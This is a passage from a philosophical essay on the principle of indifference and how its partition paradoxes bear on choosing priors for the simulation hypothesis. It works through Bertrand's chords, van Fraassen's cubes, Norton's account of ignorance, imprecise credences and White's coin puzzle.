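# The principle of indifference, inconsistent partitions and description-length priors over simulation hypotheses

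## Simulated and base-level worlds, and why the prior decides between them

The simulation hypothesis is that our world is the output of a computer running in another world. It is hard to test because a good enough simulation would look, from inside, just like an unsimulated world.

Suppose someone spends a morning at a desk, where they hear rain on the window and see a pen roll onto the floor. On one hypothesis, this happened in a *base-level world*, meaning one that no machine inside another world computes. On the other, the world is simulated, and a machine elsewhere computed the rain, the pen and the person's brain correctly in every detail. Both hypotheses predict exactly what the person observed that morning and every earlier morning they remember. How probable is each?

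### What evidence can and cannot do

Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how far a piece of evidence should shift someone's beliefs. For two competing hypotheses it is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of one probability to the other. As Soares writes it in *Bayes' rule* (2016), with $H_1$ and $H_2$ for the hypotheses and $e$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)} = \frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)}$$

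The first fraction is the prior odds. The *prior* of a hypothesis is its probability before one considers the evidence. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. The product of the two fractions is the posterior odds, the odds one should hold after considering the evidence.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace works through a small case in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). An urn holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and gets white both times, so the urn holds either one ball of each colour or two white balls. A mixed urn yields two whites with probability 1/4 and an all-white urn with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 4. Laplace gives the two hypotheses equal priors and ends with probabilities of 1/5 for the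 mixed urn and 4/5 for the all-white one. He also allows for unequal priors, in which case he multiplies each likelihood by the prior of its hypothesis. If whoever filled the urn had tossed a fair coin to choose each ball's colour, a mixed urn would have been twice as probable as an all-white one before the draws, and the same two draws would leave the odds at 2 to 4, or probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

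The base-level hypothesis and the simulation hypothesis predict the morning at the desk equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation doesn't change the odds. Someone who began at even odds stays there, as does someone who began at a million to one in favour of the base level. Even a lifetime of such mornings would leave both people's odds where their priors set them, so looking more closely at the rain can't bring them closer to agreement.

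This holds only for simulations that match a base-level world in everything the person has observed. A simulation with visible errors, or one whose operators write messages in the sky, would produce different observations, so evidence can count for or against it. Even two hypotheses that agree on all past observations may differ about future ones.

The comparison is complicated by the many simulated worlds that look nothing like this one. Suppose, with invented figures, that worlds containing a morning like the one at the desk get half of the probability someone gives to base-level worlds, but only a tenth of the probability they give to simulated worlds. The morning then favours the base level by 5 to 1. But the half and the tenth are themselves priors, since they record how the person spread belief *within* each hypothesis before the morning began. Leaving chance aside, a fully specified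 world either yields the morning or doesn't. Between any two worlds that do, the likelihood ratio is again 1, so their relative probability depends only on the prior.

### Levels and partitions

People in a simulated world could build computers and run a simulation of their own, called a *nested simulation*. The *depth* of a world is the number of levels it lies below the base level. A base-level world has depth 0, a simulation run by its inhabitants has depth 1, and nested simulations have depth 2 or more.

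Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) argues that at least one of three propositions is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a simulation. In a passage that the web page *Nick Bostrom on technology* reprints, he says that anyone who thinks they are simulated should suspect that their simulators are simulated as well, and perhaps the simulators' creators too. He admits that whether this series must end at a base level is an obscure question. (Depth as defined here assumes that it does.) He also gives a reason to doubt that simulations are deeply nested. The base-level computers must supply the computing power for every level above them, and simulating even one civilisation with advanced computing of its own might take too much. If so, he says, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to reach that stage. This prediction shows how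 two hypotheses can share a past and differ about the future. The point about computing power bears on the prior, because it gives someone grounds for thinking deep simulations improbable without pointing to anything they have seen.

Assigning priors requires a *partition*, which divides all the possibilities into cells. Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, describes the cells as mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, meaning that exactly one is true. "Base-level" and "simulated" form a partition. So do "depth 0", "depth 1", "depth 2" and "depth 3 or more". "Simulated" and "nested" do not, because a nested simulation falls under both headings and a base-level world under neither. The first two lists divide the same possibilities differently, so a rule that treats the cells of every list equally can contradict itself.

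### What the world is like, and who one is

The question about the desk has so far combined two separate questions: what the world contains, and which of its inhabitants one is. A *self-locating hypothesis* is a hypothesis about who, where or when one is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the distinction with an example from the philosopher John Perry. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised that the sack was in his own cart. Perry had correctly believed from the start that some shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged the cart only when he came to believe that *he* was that shopper. The encyclopedia also compares this kind of ignorance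 to having a map of the whole world without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

The philosopher David Lewis gave an extreme case of this, in which two gods know every fact about the world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, a person at the base level and an exact simulated duplicate with identical experiences could both be told everything about the world containing them, including that the duplicate exists, and neither would know which of the two they are.

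The question "am I simulated?" can be about what the world is like or about which person in it you are. If one candidate world contains no simulations and the other consists only of a simulation and the machine running it, the uncertainty is about what the world is like. If a single world is known to contain both simulated and unsimulated people, the uncertainty is only about which of them you are. Often the question is a mixture of the two. Bostrom relies on this distinction. Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?*, quotes him as limiting his own principle of equal treatment to "hypotheses about which observer you are".

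The formal apparatus can be extended to cover both. Eva's partitions divide up possible worlds. For self-locating questions, Lewis proposed replacing worlds with their inhabitants, so that each cell becomes a set of positions someone might occupy. He thought decision theory would need very little other change, but according to the encyclopedia this was too optimistic, as Lewis later acknowledged. Under the standard updating rule, a certainty can never be given up, yet someone who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon must give up that certainty when noon comes. "I am simulated" doesn't raise this problem, provided that nobody moves between levels, because its truth doesn't change over time, so the odds calculation for the desk can stand.

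### The principle of indifference

The axioms of probability require that probabilities add up properly, and Bayes' rule connects the probabilities before the evidence with those after it, but almost any prior satisfies both. Eva gives this as the reason for wanting a further rule. The best-known candidate is the *principle of indifference*, which assigns probability $1/n$ to each cell of a partition with $n$ cells if no evidence favours any of them.

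The principle of indifference is older than its name. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short history from Longwood University, finds an early version in Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* of 1713, where each ball in an urn is equally likely to be drawn because there is no reason why one should emerge more readily than another. Laplace built the classical theory of probability on the same idea. He reduces the possible events to a number of "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided, and defines the probability of an outcome as the number of cases that favour it divided by the total number of cases. On this account, probability depends partly on our ignorance, so it changes as we learn more. If one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two only white, and we don't know which is which, a ball drawn from the third urn has a 1/3 probability of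 being black. If we then learn that the first urn holds white balls, the probability rises to 1/2.

Johannes von Kries stated the rule in general terms in 1886 and called it the principle of insufficient reason. John Maynard Keynes found that name clumsy and renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (Keynes, 1921). As he worded it, if we know of no reason to assert one of several alternatives rather than another, then relative to that knowledge they have equal probability. Later writers disagree about whether he supported the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls him "no friend of the principle", while *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a defence of the classical theory, says he defended it. Both readings have some basis. Keynes thought that the rule as it stood "may lead to paradoxical and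 even contradictory conclusions", so he looked for a modified version that would not.

The principle of indifference works best in cases like dice, where hardly anyone objects to the probabilities it gives. Nothing favours any of a die's six faces over the others, so each has probability 1/6. Three of the faces are even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. Two dice have thirty-six equally possible pairs of results, so the probability of a double one is 1/36.

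Part of the answer is physical symmetry. *On the Principle of Indifference* explains it with a machine that can launch a coin at ten different velocities, with the coin loaded either heads up or tails up, which makes twenty possible tosses. If the coin is perfectly symmetrical, every toss that ends in heads has a counterpart, at the same velocity with the coin turned over, that ends in tails, so heads and tails get ten tosses each. If the coin is lopsided, some tosses lose their counterparts, and one side gets more tosses than the other. The same reasoning applies to a die if one turns it in the hand before throwing. Symmetry alone is not enough, because someone still has to treat the twenty tosses as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference again. But anybody who doubts the 1/6 for a die can also test it by throwing the die six thousand times and keeping a tally.

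With base-level and simulated worlds, neither support is obviously available. No quarter-turn takes one to the other, and nobody has a tally of worlds.

The desk does not supply the missing support, even though the evidence there is perfectly balanced. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable under each hypothesis. It does not mean that each *hypothesis* is equally probable given the evidence, which the encyclopedia's entry on probability describes as the most obvious definition of symmetrically balanced evidence. By Bayes' rule, a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the hypotheses equally probable only if their priors were already equal. So someone who looks at the desk, finds no sign either way and settles on one half has reached that figure by applying the principle of indifference to a partition with two cells.

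### The competing views

A rival approach gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Usually, one writes each hypothesis out in full in a fixed programming language and roughly halves its prior for each extra bit of length.

Some philosophers hold that the principle of indifference fails, while others think it works with the right partition. A third group gives equal weight to simulated and unsimulated observers instead of weighing worlds. Those who prefer description length disagree about whether it favours the base level or simulators. Others deny that there is anything to rank.

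## How equal priors over different partitions contradict one another

The simplest case against the principle of indifference is Keynes's example of the colour of a book that nobody has seen. We have no more reason to expect the cover to be red than not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2 as well. A cover of a single colour can't be two of these at once, so the probability that it is red, black or blue should be the sum of the three. As the philosopher of science John Norton points out in *Problems for Probability*, that sum is 3/2, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1.

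No step is wrong on its own. "Red" and "not red" form a proper partition, and so do the other two pairs. The contradiction, called a *partition inconsistency*, appears only when someone applies the principle to several partitions of the same possibilities.

### Three possibilities are enough

In another of Keynes's examples, a man comes from an unknown one of three countries: France, Ireland or Great Britain. If we assign the three countries equal probabilities, France gets 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into "the British Isles", only two cells remain and France gets 1/2. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, finds the same structure in all the paradoxes of this family. We assign equal probabilities, redescribe the possibilities (usually by merging or splitting cells) and assign equal probabilities again.

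The problem is general. Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and suppose that a probability function $P$ is uniform over every partition of them. The partition into all $n$ possibilities requires

$$P(A_1) = \frac{1}{n}$$

while the partition into $A_1$ and "not $A_1$" requires

$$P(A_1) = \frac{1}{2}$$

With three or more possibilities, no probability function can assign equal probabilities within every partition. If $n$ possibilities are listed separately, each gets $1/n$, but if all but one are grouped together, the remaining one gets $1/2$. These values agree only if $n = 2$, as with a single coin toss, because the two partitions are then the same. For levels of simulation they disagree, since "base-level" gets $1/2$ against "simulated" but $1/4$ against depth 1, depth 2 and depth 3 or more.

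Applying the principle only to the finest partition, the one with the most specific cells, isn't enough to resolve the contradiction, because fineness alone doesn't make a partition the right one. For two tossed coins, people learn to give 1/4 to each of the four detailed outcomes instead of 1/3 each to "no heads", "one head" and "two heads", because one head can happen in two ways. Norton notes that the quarters rest on our knowledge that the coins are fair and neither toss affects the other. If two coins are simply on display and we don't know how they got there, we have no such grounds for the quarters. A collector may have arranged them to show both faces, in which case one head is certain.

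The book's possible colours don't even have a finest partition, because visible light runs continuously from wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres, and any band of colours can be split again.

Norton also gives a finite example in which two partitions are equally coarse and equally natural. Thirteen squares form a diamond, with 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares in its rows and likewise in its columns. Someone has picked a square, and we don't know how. If we are indifferent between the five rows, each has probability 1/5. The top and bottom rows each consist of a single square in the middle column, so the middle column has a probability of at least 2/5. But indifference between the columns gives it 1/5. A quarter-turn of the board changes rows into columns, so any reason to favour the rows is equally a reason to favour the columns. If we instead give each square probability 1/13, neither the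 rows nor the columns are equally probable.

### Cubes and chords

When a quantity varies continuously, the principle of indifference assigns equal probability to intervals of equal length, which makes the probability density uniform. In *Indifference*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989) applies this rule to a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks how probable it is that a cube has an edge of at most 1 cm.

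If a cube's edge can be up to 2 cm long, a uniform density over length gives a probability of 1/2 that the edge is at most 1 cm. We could also describe the same cubes by the area of a face, which ranges up to 4 cm². An edge of at most 1 cm means a face of at most 1 cm², which is a quarter of that range, so a uniform density over area gives 1/4. Volume ranges up to 8 cm³, and the same cubes have volumes of at most 1 cm³, so a uniform density over volume gives 1/8.

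The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a more elaborate example at the end of the nineteenth century. He asked how probable it is that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. If the circle has radius $r$, each side of the triangle has length $r\sqrt{3}$ and lies $r/2$ from the centre. A chord is therefore longer than the side exactly when it lies less than $r/2$ from the centre.

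If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform between 0 and $r$, the probability that the chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, because it is longer whenever that distance is less than $r/2$. If we instead fix one end of the chord and let the other fall uniformly on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. With one corner of the triangle at the fixed end, the three corners divide the circumference into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if it ends in the opposite arc. If we let the chord's midpoint fall uniformly over the circle's area, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint must land in a concentric circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area.

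Bertrand's own verdict, in Norton's translation, was: "None of the three is wrong, none is correct, the question is badly posed." (The physicist E. T. Jaynes later argued that the symmetries of the problem single out one of the answers.)

### Why uniform densities conflict

Edge length and face area determine each other, so a density over one fixes a density over the other. In general, if $x$ has density $p(x)$, and $y$ is a smooth function of $x$ that always rises or always falls, then the density of $y$ is

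$$q(y) = p(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|$$

The factor $|dx/dy|$ measures how much of the range of $x$ corresponds to a small piece of the range of $y$. If $p$ is constant, $q$ is constant only when this factor is too, which means that $y$ must be a linear function of $x$. Converting centimetres into inches is linear, so it does no harm. Squaring a length is not. If edges are uniform between 0 and 2 cm, then $p(x) = 1/2$, and the face area $a = x^2$ has the density

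$$q(a) = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{a}}$$

If a square's side length has a uniform density between 0 and 2, the density over its area is much higher near 0 than near 4. The probability that the area is between 0 and 1 is then 1/2, whereas a uniform density over area would make it 1/4.

In Bertrand's chord problem, the fraction of the circle's area within a distance $d$ of its centre is $(d/r)^2$, so choosing a chord by its distance from the centre and choosing it by its midpoint give different results, for the same reason that equal priors over edge length and face area disagree. The position of the chord's free end is also nonlinearly related to the chord's distance from the centre, through a cosine.

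A uniform density over wavelength does not solve the problem with the book example either. Light can be described equally well by its frequency, which is inversely proportional to its wavelength. Norton takes three bands of equal width, from 400 to 500, 500 to 600 and 600 to 700 nanometres. Their widths in frequency are about 150, 100 and 70 terahertz. A uniform density over wavelength therefore gives the three bands equal probabilities, while a uniform density over frequency gives them unequal ones.

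### Wine and water

Someone could try to justify preferring one description of the cubes, perhaps because the factory's machines set edge lengths and not volumes. This kind of answer is harder to give for a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises.

A glass contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3. How probable is it that there is at most twice as much wine as water? The range from 1/3 to 3 has length 8/3, and the part of it up to 2 has length 5/3, so a uniform density over the ratio of wine to water gives

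$$\frac{5/3}{8/3} = \frac{5}{8}$$

But the ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3. There is at most twice as much wine as water exactly when this ratio is at least 1/2, and the part of the range from 1/2 to 3 has length 5/2. A uniform density over the ratio of water to wine therefore gives

$$\frac{5/2}{8/3} = \frac{15}{16}$$

for the same mixture. Wine's share of the whole glass, which lies between 1/4 and 3/4, yields yet another answer, 5/6.

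Norton, who uses a range from 1/2 to 2, considers this the strongest form of the paradox. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" exchanges the descriptions of the two ratios, so any feature that might recommend one has an exact counterpart in the other. The symmetry requires both ratios to have the same density, but if either density is uniform, the other is not. Norton concludes that the principle applies to neither ratio, so there is no correct one to choose.

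Some densities do respect the symmetry. The best known is proportional to $1/x$, which gives equal probability to equal *proportional* steps, so the range from 1/3 to 1 gets as much as the range from 1 to 3. It gives about 0.82 for the wine question, whichever ratio we use. As van Fraassen shows, it also gives consistent answers about cubes. If we know that an edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is 0.63, and the equivalent question about the area of a face gives the same figure.

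But this solution fails when the same glass is described differently, as in an example van Fraassen credits to Peter Milne. A glass holds 10 cc of liquid, including at least 1 cc of wine and at least 1 cc of water. The probability that at least 5 cc is water is 0.5 if we apply the $1/x$ density to the ratio of wine to water, but 0.267 if we apply it to water's share of the liquid. The answers differ because the density keeps its form when a quantity is multiplied by a constant or raised to a power, but converting a ratio to a share also requires addition.

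Norton proves that ignorance can imply so many symmetries that no probability density satisfies them all. Suppose we know only that some quantity $x$ is between 0 and 1. We could describe it equally well by $1 - x$, which also lies between 0 and 1, and applying the same formula again returns $x$. The same is true of $(1-x)/(1+x)$. If our ignorance is the same under each description, the density should be too. With $1 - x$, this means that $x$ is as likely to be below 1/2 as above 1/2. With $(1-x)/(1+x)$, it means that $x$ is as likely to be below 1/2 as above 1/3. So $x$ is as likely to be above 1/2 as above 1/3, which leaves no probability for the range between them. Repeating the argument with other cut-off points leaves no probability anywhere, but the total must be 1.

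### Van Fraassen against logical probability

Van Fraassen concludes from these cases that there is no *logical probability*, a unique probability that a hypothesis has on logical grounds alone. His objection is itself a symmetry argument. He says that essentially similar problems must have the same solution, and that the question about the cubes is the same problem whether one puts it in terms of length or volume. A rule that gives 1/2 for length and 1/8 for volume violates this requirement, which is a deeper symmetry than the one the rule satisfies.

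He doesn't think Bertrand's verdict helps the principle. If the question is badly posed until someone tells us which quantity to treat as uniform, we can't use the principle until we have the information it was supposed to replace.

The principle does have some impressive successes. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon asked how likely a needle is to cross a line when dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines, two needle-lengths apart. He assumed that the needle's angle and the distance from its point to the nearest line are uniformly distributed and independent, and calculated a probability of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. People have since carried out the experiment several times, with excellent agreement, so Buffon seems to have predicted how needles behave by reasoning alone.

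Van Fraassen replies that a different choice of quantity gives a different prediction. If we treat how far the needle extends perpendicular to the lines as uniform, instead of its angle, the probability of a crossing is 1/4. There is a good reason to prefer Buffon's choice, since his answer, unlike the other, stays the same if someone rotates the lines on the floor. But whether the direction of the lines actually has no effect on how needles fall is an empirical question that logic can't settle. Van Fraassen considers a successful prediction of this kind good luck, because the world happens to fit the model used in the calculation.

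This is a strong argument against using indifference to predict frequencies. It bears less directly on priors for the simulation hypothesis, where nobody is trying to predict frequencies. But his cube argument doesn't depend on frequencies, because the principle gives several different numbers even to someone who wants only a single reasonable degree of belief.

### Norton's account of ignorance

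Norton thinks most people have blamed the wrong premise for the contradiction. He regards it as close to a platitude that we shouldn't favour either of two alternatives if no reasons distinguish them. The contradiction arises only if we also assume that this indifference must be represented by a probability, and he rejects that assumption instead.

Suppose that someone in complete ignorance assigns each country in Keynes's example the same value, $I$, which needn't be a number but must lie between the values of certain falsehood and certain truth. If Ireland and Great Britain are then merged into the British Isles, France is still the same proposition, so it keeps the value $I$. Since they are just as ignorant between France and the British Isles, the British Isles get $I$ too. By repeating this step, Norton shows that in complete ignorance every *contingent* proposition, meaning one that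 logic alone makes neither true nor false, has the same value $I$ as each of its contingent parts.

Norton reaches the same result by considering negation. Suppose we are waiting for a coded message and have a book that translates a certain code as "sea". We then learn that the sender is using a different book, in which that code means "not sea". If we know nothing about the matter, this shouldn't change how strongly we believe what the message will tell us, so "sea" and "not sea" must have the same value. He adds the rule that a proposition never has less support than another that implies it, and it again follows that every contingent proposition has the value $I$.

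This removes the contradiction because the paradoxes all rely on *additivity*, the rule that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities when A and B can't both be true. "Red", "not red" and "red, black or blue" now all have the value $I$, so there are no probabilities of 1/2 to add up, and the probability for France no longer has to be both 1/3 and 1/2.

The drawback, which Norton accepts, is that values of $I$ cannot be added or updated by Bayes' rule. The rule requires prior odds, and two hypotheses with the value $I$ have none. Treating their equal values as odds of 1 to 1 would put red at even odds with not-red, black with not-black and blue with not-blue, which would bring back the original contradiction. So someone in Norton's state of ignorance cannot learn from evidence by Bayes' rule until they have some other reason to adopt a probability.

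Norton doesn't discuss how such a person should make decisions, but a similar problem arises there. Calculating the expected value of a bet means multiplying each payoff by its probability, and $I$ isn't a number one can multiply by. Some bets can still be compared. For example, a prize if the book is red or black is at least as good as the same prize if it is red, because it pays out in every case in which the other does. But Norton's account doesn't determine whether to choose a bet that pays £100 if the book is red or one that pays £10 if it isn't, because both outcomes have the value $I$.

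It would be unfair to treat this as a refutation, because Norton is describing *complete* ignorance, and perhaps a person who knows nothing has no basis for choosing between those bets. He thinks the state has at least one proper use, in reasoning about certain indeterministic physical systems. To those who would save the principle by limiting it to cases that meet some condition, he replies by asking what we should do if we don't know whether the condition holds.

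### Using many probability functions at once

Another response holds that a person's *credence* (degree of belief) can be imprecise, and that a set of probability functions represents it better than a single function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion on everything and together represent what the person believes.

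Two coins illustrate the motivation for using a committee. We know that one is fair and know nothing about how the other is weighted. Anyone who assigns a single probability by indifference gives heads 1/2 for both coins, although only the fair coin's figure is based on knowledge of its weighting. In a committee, every member gives the fair coin 1/2, but their probabilities for the other coin range from 0 to 1. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi as saying that a precise figure can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, though Elga disagrees.

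Sets of probability functions also avoid the wine and water paradox. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Jake Chandler, which sets two requirements for suspending judgement about a quantity. One should treat intervals of equal size alike and also suspend judgement about any other quantity that describes the same thing, such as the reciprocal. No single density meets both requirements, but the set of *all* probability functions does. Its members' probabilities range from 0 to 1 for any interval that leaves some possibilities out, whether the ratio is wine to water or water to wine.

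The result looks rather like Norton's single value $I$, except that each member's probabilities still add up. Norton thinks that imitating a non-additive state with a collection of additive ones is indirect and imperfect. Complete ignorance should look the same if we replace every proposition by its negation. But when we do this to a probability function, the result gives 0 to what is certainly true and 1 to what is certainly false, so it is no longer a probability function.

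A more practical worry is that a person with such a set may be unable to learn. Suppose the members' odds for one hypothesis against another take every possible value, and evidence arrives that favours the hypothesis by 100 to 1. Even odds become 100 to 1, and odds of 1 to 10,000 become 1 to 100. Whatever odds we pick, some member started at a hundredth of them and has now reached them. Every member with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 has moved, yet the set still covers the whole range. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

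Inertia makes no difference in the case of the morning at the desk, because that evidence wouldn't move a precise prior either, but it matters for simulations that can be detected. Suppose someone sees what looks like a message in the sky from the simulation's operators, and the message is a thousand times more probable if the world is simulated than if it isn't. If they began with the full range of probabilities from 0 to 1 for "simulated", they would still have that range afterwards.

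The usual reply is that nobody should start from the complete range. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone who starts in complete ignorance stays there, but pointed out that a slightly narrower set of probabilities can lead to reasonable conclusions. If the set runs from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, evidence that favors the hypothesis by 100 to 1 narrows it to between about 0.92 and 0.999. Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that the complete range is never a legitimate state of belief. Others have proposed changing the rule for updating so that it drops members that gave the evidence an extremely low probability.

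These replies restore learning, but the limits themselves need to be justified. If having no evidence means giving each hypothesis a probability of at least 0.1, then the probabilities in a partition into eleven colours add up to at least 1.1, when they should add up to 1. Any fixed minimum above zero leads to the same problem once the partition is fine enough. Someone who uses limits therefore has to vary them from one partition to another, and needs a reason for the choice, just as a defender of equal priors does.

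Elga's objection to imprecise credences concerns the decisions they seem to permit. Suppose a person's probabilities for a proposition range from 0 to 1, and someone offers them two bets, one after the other. One bet loses £10 if the proposition is true and wins £15 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. Each bet alone is worth taking on some of those probabilities but not on others, so refusing it looks permissible. But anyone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of £5. Elga argued that no decision rule for imprecise credences could rule this out. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that Elga hadn't shown this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some rules do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has since acknowledged this, although the rule Chandler recommends has odd consequences elsewhere.

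### White's coin puzzle

Roger White's coin puzzle is meant to show that imprecise credences are irrational. It begins with a proposition $q$ about which you have no idea. *A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle* (Lingamneni, 2014) uses the example that Charibert I of France reigned before Chilperic I. White knows whether $q$ is true. He writes "$q$" on one side of a fair coin and "not $q$" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, and then tosses it. It lands with "$q$" facing up.

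You now know that $q$ is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so your credence in the two must be the same. White thinks that the toss gave you no evidence about whether $q$ is true or whether the coin landed heads. If so, your credence in heads is still 1/2, so your credence in $q$ must also be 1/2, and must have been all along. White concludes that you should have applied the principle of indifference to $q$.

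A person with a committee gets a different result. Let $H$ be heads and $U$ the observation that "$q$" is facing up. For each member,

$$P(H \mid U) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}P(q)}{\tfrac{1}{2}P(q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P(q)\bigr)} = P(q)$$

Before the toss, every member gave heads a probability of 1/2. Afterwards, each gives heads whatever probability they gave $q$, so the committee's probabilities for heads cover the whole range from 0 to 1. This widening is called *dilation*. It seems perverse that you could know the coin was fair, see a sentence you can't evaluate, and end up with no opinion about heads.

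Defenders of imprecise credences deny that seeing $q$ face up is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads. It would be excellent evidence for heads if you were almost sure of $q$, and for tails if you were almost sure that $q$ was false. It is irrelevant only if your credence in $q$ is exactly 1/2, and a person who has suspended judgement hasn't settled on 1/2.

This reply seems right, and the example of the unseen book supports it. Suppose White plays the game with "the book is red", and you have a precise credence of 1/3 in red. If "red" comes up, your credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Your credences here are all precise, yet seeing "red" still bears on whether the coin landed heads. White could say that his argument applies only to propositions about which you have no evidence. But then it applies equally to red, black and blue, and gives each of them 1/2.

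The second part of the puzzle is harder to dismiss. You know before the toss that your credence in heads will dilate whichever side comes up. According to van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, your present credence should match the credence you expect to have later. So it seems you should have had no opinion about heads even before the toss, although you knew the coin was fair. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise credence in White's case.

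One possible reply is that the two future states only look alike. A member who gives $q$ a probability of 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "$q$" comes up and 0.1 if "not $q$" does. The average is 1/2, so each member satisfies Reflection. The committee's range for heads is the same in both cases, but its members have changed places within it. How convincing this reply is depends on whether Reflection applies to each member's probabilities or to the range as a whole, and the Reflection Principle was not designed for sets of probabilities.

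White also imagines playing the game many times, with a new proposition in each round. After each toss, someone offers you a bet on heads that costs a third of what it pays. If your credence has dilated, then under a cautious betting rule you would refuse every time, although half of the tosses land heads and you would make money by accepting. Lingamneni answers that you should accept if the offer comes after every toss, because the seller can't influence how often you win. But Lingamneni adds that a seller who knows some history could offer the bet only when the coin has probably landed tails, and then you would lose.

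The same danger faces anyone who follows White and trades bets on heads at even odds after every toss. In the long run, they will lose money to someone who gets 70% of French history questions right and can choose when to bet. So there is a good reason to treat heads differently once the writing is visible, even though the coin is fair. Lingamneni admits that the cautious betting rule doesn't fully capture this, since it refuses both offers made after every toss and selective ones.

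White still has to explain why red, black and blue do not each get 1/2. He answers that the mistake comes before any probabilities enter the argument, in the claim that our evidence is evenly balanced over each of these partitions.

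## The view that indifference can be saved by choosing the right partition

White and other philosophers think that the contradictions come from applying the principle of indifference where it doesn't belong. If only some partitions are suitable for equal priors, the principle need never give conflicting probabilities. Defenders of this view have to explain how someone with no evidence about which cell is true can recognise a suitable partition, because the principle is meant to help people in that position.

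### Keynes and indivisible alternatives

Keynes himself proposed a rule of this kind. *On the Principle of Indifference* explains it with a card drawn from an ordinary pack. "Spade" and "not a spade" form a partition, but Keynes doesn't give them equal probabilities, because "not a spade" divides into hearts, clubs and diamonds, while "spade" doesn't divide into alternatives of the same form. The four suits don't divide into further suits, so each gets 1/4. Similarly, the rule forbids giving France and the British Isles 1/2 each, because the British Isles divide into two countries and France does not. Keynes counts the meanings of words as part of our evidence, so knowing that "not a spade" covers three suits is a reason to think it more probable than "spade".

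This works if the division stops somewhere. A continuous quantity has no smallest parts, so Keynes cut a line into $m$ intervals of equal length and applied the principle to those. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, replied that Keynes's conditions fail because they admit this case and others like it. Van Fraassen's cubes show why that is a problem. We can cut the range of edge lengths into two intervals of 1 cm, or the range of face areas into four intervals of 1 cm². The intervals within each list have the same form and size, so the rule permits both lists, and the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is again 1/2 by length and 1/4 by area. Finer cuts don't help, since a thousand equal intervals still give 1/2 for length and 1/4 for area.

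Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, points out that equal probabilities can't add up to 1 over a countably infinite list, one whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If each item gets the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each gets 0, the total is 0. The statistician Bruno de Finetti avoided this by requiring probabilities to add up only over finite lists. Each item can then have probability 0, even though one of them must be true.

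Keynes could accept many of these gaps because he didn't think that every probability has a numerical value. Broad (1922), reviewing Keynes's book, explained that on this view we can measure probabilities only in the fairly rare cases that split into equally probable alternatives, such as games of chance and drawing balls from bags.

The rule also has trouble with bags. Suppose a bag holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and we draw two. Keynes gives 1/4 to each of the four sequences, because "one of each colour" divides into black-then-white and white-then-black. A black first ball then leaves the probability of a black second ball at 1/2. In a longer series, even ninety-nine black balls in a row would leave the probability of another at 1/2. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected that this makes it impossible to learn from experience. He gave 1/3 each to "two black", "one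 black" and "none black", and split the 1/3 for "one black" equally between its two sequences. On his figures, a black first ball raises the probability of a black second ball from 1/2 to 2/3.

*On the Principle of Indifference* finds Carnap's choice no more satisfactory. Infinitely many other assignments also allow learning, and Carnap's allows it where it shouldn't. If we know that half the balls are black and we replace each ball after drawing it, earlier draws should not change the probability that the next ball is black.

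### Jaynes and symmetries between problems

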